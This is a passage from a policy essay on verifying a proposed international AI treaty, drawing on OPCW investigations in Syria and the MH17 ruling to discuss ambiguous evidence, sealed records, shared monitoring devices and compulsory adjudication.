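A single alarm is enough to ask the state for an explanation, but far from enough to accuse it. Adding more checks makes a finding more reliable only if the checks are independent. If three checks all assume that chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, but the state's engineers are unusually bad and achieve less, all three will be wrong. The Syrian investigations had a similar weakness where witnesses, samples and flight warnings all came through the same local networks.

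In an appendix, Baker and colleagues set out steps for handling ambiguous findings. The agency first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remain, it investigates the suspicious site more intensively, for example by inspecting a larger random sample of chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA similarly recounts all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow, and expensive enough that the state has a reason to keep good records. After that, the agency can ask for more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, demand a pause.

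Their last option is a partial penalty, which would punish only part of the offence or be imposed only with some probability. This is meant to deter states from splitting a large violation into many small ones that each look ambiguous. The aim is sensible, but in the table's second row a penalty would fall on an innocent state almost one time in four. More monitoring would be fairer at that stage.

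The appendix does not specify who moves a disputed case from one step to the next, what the agency publishes, how the accused replies, or what happens if the evidence is still ambiguous after every step. The Syrian case suggests that ambiguous evidence needs its own rule. The agency should be able to publish "not established" as a result, as the OPCW in effect did over Al-Yarmouk, without either side presenting this as proof of innocence or guilt.

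The draft treaty is even vaguer. It requires "credible information" for a special inspection and sets no standard for the Council's finding of a violation. Yet it lets any party take "Protective Actions", including military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. These actions are meant to be a last resort, and the party must publish its reasons, but it does not have to wait for the Council to find a violation. The treaty would thus allow air strikes before inspectors arrive, as happened after Douma.

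### Evidence that several parties can check

Russia disputed the Douma samples, which Syria could test for itself, less than it disputed evidence that outsiders could not examine, such as the three expert studies and the flight observations. This comparison is only suggestive, because chlorine in the cylinders also fit Russia's own account.

The draft treaty would have the United States and China check the evidence separately. Before any training run above 10²² operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would see the code, the data and an estimate of the operations, and the run would need written approval from both. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it received. China would then have little basis for complaining that it had not seen the evidence, as Russia did over Douma in one of its stronger objections.

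If the American and Chinese governments agreed about a third country, their finding would be hard to dismiss. But they would often be checking each other, and the treaty has no way to break a tie. If American analysts put utilisation at 40 per cent and Chinese analysts put it at 15, most other governments would probably believe their ally. A panel of specialists from other countries could repeat the calculation, but such specialists are scarce, and both governments would have to let them see the data.

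Sharing everything with both governments would also endanger sources. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it also says that the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to the agency could not know which rule it would follow. The draft allows anonymous reports, which would help, but an anonymous source is easier to dismiss.

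Repeating a computation would be much safer because it needs no informant, but the two results have to match. Computers round numbers, and when many chips add the same numbers in a different order, the rounding can change the answer. A guilty state could blame a mismatch on rounding, and an innocent state might get a mismatch because of it. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to repeating what a trained model has done and offer a fix for each, such as recording the random numbers used and doing the arithmetic with whole numbers. An agreement should require these fixes in advance where repeat checks depend on them.

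### Sealed records and shared instruments

Disclosing more of a test's output helps persuade outsiders, but it also exposes secrets. Sceptics have nothing to check if a test reports only yes or no. However, Baker and colleagues note that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal a training method, although copying a large model would take far more. An agency could start with a yes-or-no result and ask for more detail only in a dispute, provided that the inspected state could not rewrite its records in the meantime.

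A cryptographic commitment lets inspectors detect such rewriting. The state runs a file, such as a month's computing log, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one figure in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The state gives the agency the string and keeps the file. If a dispute arises a year later, the state shows inspectors the file, and they recalculate the string to see whether the file has changed.

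If a record is short, the state has to add a long random number to it before calculating the string. Otherwise, inspectors who knew that a file contained only a utilisation figure between 0 and 100 per cent could try every value until one produced the same string.

The OPCW could have used this method for its own evidence. If it had published a string for each of its three expert studies in March 2019, nobody could later have accused it of rewriting them in response to criticism. It could also have published a string for the flight observers' log in 2023 and released the log after Assad fell, when the observers were safer. Until then, sceptics would have had to take the contents on trust, since a string proves only that some file existed.

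A commitment also cannot show that the original record was true or complete. If the air force had sealed the Hama flight log on the night of the Kafr Zeita attack, investigators would know that nobody had altered it since, but not whether it left out a secret mission. For the same reason, inspectors could learn nothing about an undeclared data centre from the sealed logs of declared ones, even if those logs were perfect.

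A state might also refuse to open its records. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to deal with non-cooperation: presuming the state guilty, or treating the refusal as a separate breach of procedure. The second is better because an innocent state may refuse out of fear of spies. Under such a rule, Syria's silence towards the IIT would itself have counted as a breach.

The data must also last until the dispute is settled, which the Douma cylinders did not. The draft treaty forbids states from destroying AI chips without supervision, and an agreement needs a similar rule for logs and meter readings. Cost is not an obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing what users send to a large model adds roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a stronger objection, and they suggest keeping such data for perhaps only a few days. That would be long enough for routine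 checks but far too short for a dispute like the one over Douma, so the agency should be able to order a state to preserve specific records as soon as it suspects a violation.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a monitoring device that the other had built alone. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides vet, and small computing clusters that both sides guard, where software would analyse the readings without showing them to anyone. The two sides could build more devices than they need and take apart a random sample to check for tampering. If someone had tampered with 10 out of 100 devices, dismantling 20 would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If someone had tampered with only one, the chance would be 20 per cent. Even dismantling every device might not reveal a flaw in the shared design that only one side understood.

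This would still be a great improvement on UNSCOM, whose Iraqi hosts had no such way to check its camera system for hidden American equipment. But Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

### Published dissents and expert studies

An inspector who disagrees with a finding should be able to write down why. The agency should remove any secrets from the dissent and publish it alongside the finding, with a reply. The accused state could then not claim that the agency had hidden the dissent. In March 2019, such a reply could have dealt with Henderson's 500-metre drop height, and the FFM would also have had to admit how little it could say about the bounce at Location 4.

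The International Court of Justice already publishes its judges' dissents with its decisions, and its 1962 opinion on UN peacekeeping costs remains influential although five of the fourteen judges voted against it. A confidential route for dissent is less useful. The US State Department has had one for its diplomats since 1971, but when 51 of them used it in 2016 to call for strikes against Assad's forces, their memo soon reached the New York Times.

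Publishing dissents would have drawbacks. The accused would quote them, governments might pressure staff from their own countries to write them, and replies would take time. A two-week deadline would limit the delay. If dissents became routine, each one would attract less attention, which is appropriate when the team is large.

The draft treaty's whistleblower rules cover people who report violations or other dangerous activities. They would protect an inspector who believed the agency was overlooking a secret training run, but apparently not one who believed, as Henderson did, that it was accusing an innocent state. If the agency protected only the first inspector, accused states would have a fair reason to call it biased.

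The agency should publish expert studies alongside the finding that relies on them, withholding the experts' names if they need protection. For a training run, it could publish the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation at which the run would break the cap. Readers who preferred the state's figure for utilisation could then check whether the run would still have broken the cap. But a state would also learn how much the agency can detect, and could plan its next violation around those limits. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing its reasoning about the disputed run while keeping the sensitivity of its instruments secret.

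### Inspections and findings that the accused cannot block

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The draft treaty borrows the challenge inspection but reverses this rule, so an inspection goes ahead only if the Council agrees by consensus. An accused country would have to grant access within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself, a finding that it had violated the treaty, or the Council's criticism if it bombed a data centre.

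The drafters' understandable reason for this is that no agreement would work without both powers and neither would accept being outvoted. Barring the accused from voting would not solve the problem alone, because if one member of a two-member Council accused the other, nobody would be left to decide. The Council would need more members. It would also need more contributors, because under the draft its members pay for the regular budget, and if only two paid, each would have great power over the agency's work.

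Russia could veto UN sanctions on Syria but not the IIT's reports. This suggests a compromise in which an AI treaty would let the United States and China veto penalties but not inspections or reports. They might still refuse to sign, but if they could block any finding against themselves, the treaty would give other countries little assurance about the two states that matter most.

A right to inspect is not enough if governments are unwilling to use it. No state requested a challenge inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, which included most of the Syrian war. An AI agency should therefore be able to start an inspection itself, so that no government has to risk a quarrel with a great power by requesting one.

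### Compulsory rulings: the case of flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The case is a good test of compulsory adjudication, in which one state can take another to a tribunal without the other's consent. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, allows this by letting any member bring a dispute to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The parties to the dispute may not vote on it, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice.

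| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chicago Convention | 2025 draft AI treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes needed to find a breach | Two-thirds, if there is no consensus | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Accused member's power | Can vote, no veto | Cannot vote | Can veto |
| Appeal to a court | Only by agreement | Yes | None provided |

Australia and the Netherlands brought their case against Russia over the downing of flight MH17 to the ICAO Council in 2022. The Council ruled in March 2023 that it had jurisdiction, as the Australian ministers Wong and Dreyfus (2023) announced. Russia took part until 17 June 2024, when it withdrew from what it called a "farce" and complained that it had been shut out of the investigation, according to *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). On 12 May 2025 the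 Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO, and held that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute, according to *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026).

Russia first responded to the ruling as it had to the IIT. TASS quoted the foreign ministry as calling the ruling illegitimate and saying that Russia would not recognise it. An explicit mandate did not stop Russia from contesting the Council's authority. But on 18 September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, the first case it had brought there. It said that appealing did not mean it recognised the Council's actions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17 downing, challenging ICAO findings* (2025).

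Its main legal argument is that the Chicago Convention does not restrict what states do in an armed conflict. Article 89 does preserve the "freedom of action" of states at war. Pezzano replies that an aggressor should not benefit from a war it started, but concedes this would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body had found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Some of Russia's objections deserve an answer. The Council consists of government representatives, not judges, and Russia says the Council relied on a criminal investigation that Australia and the Netherlands had helped to run. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because Russia walked out before the Council ruled on the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights, which consists of judges, also found Russia responsible in 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement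 by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026).

Compulsory adjudication changed Russia's behaviour. Russia told the IIT only that the team had no legal basis, but it has now given a court nine grounds of appeal and evidence that its opponents can challenge. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said she was sure the court would be impartial. Her statement would make it more awkward for Russia to call the court biased if it lost. The ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025) reports that Iran has also appealed against an ICAO Council decision, in a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain. The right to appeal to a court evidently attracts even governments that distrust the body below it.

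The International Civil Aviation Organization Council's ruling that Russia was responsible for downing flight MH17 has not yet produced any redress. The Netherlands and Australia wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. But the Chicago Convention suspends most Council decisions during an appeal, and in November 2026, more than 12 years after the attack, the International Court of Justice was still considering the case. Even a final judgment may not bring redress, since Russia ignored the court's March 2022 order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

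ICAO also handled publication badly. The Council adopted its written reasons on 30 June 2025, seven weeks after the vote, and ICAO had still not published them by March 2026. The public could read them only because Russia had attached them to its appeal.

The United States and China both belong to the Chicago Convention, so they have accepted compulsory adjudication in at least one field. Neither has a good record of accepting rulings against it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. If an AI treaty allowed appeals to a court, either country might well respond to a loss in a similar way, but other governments would at least have a judgment to rely on.

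Such a treaty should not copy the Chicago Convention's rule that an appeal suspends a decision, because a state could complete dozens of training runs while the judges deliberated. The same article contains a better model. If the Council finds that an airline is violating the Convention, that decision normally stays in force unless it is overturned on appeal. An order to pause a training run could work the same way, with compensation for the state if the court later found that the agency had been wrong.
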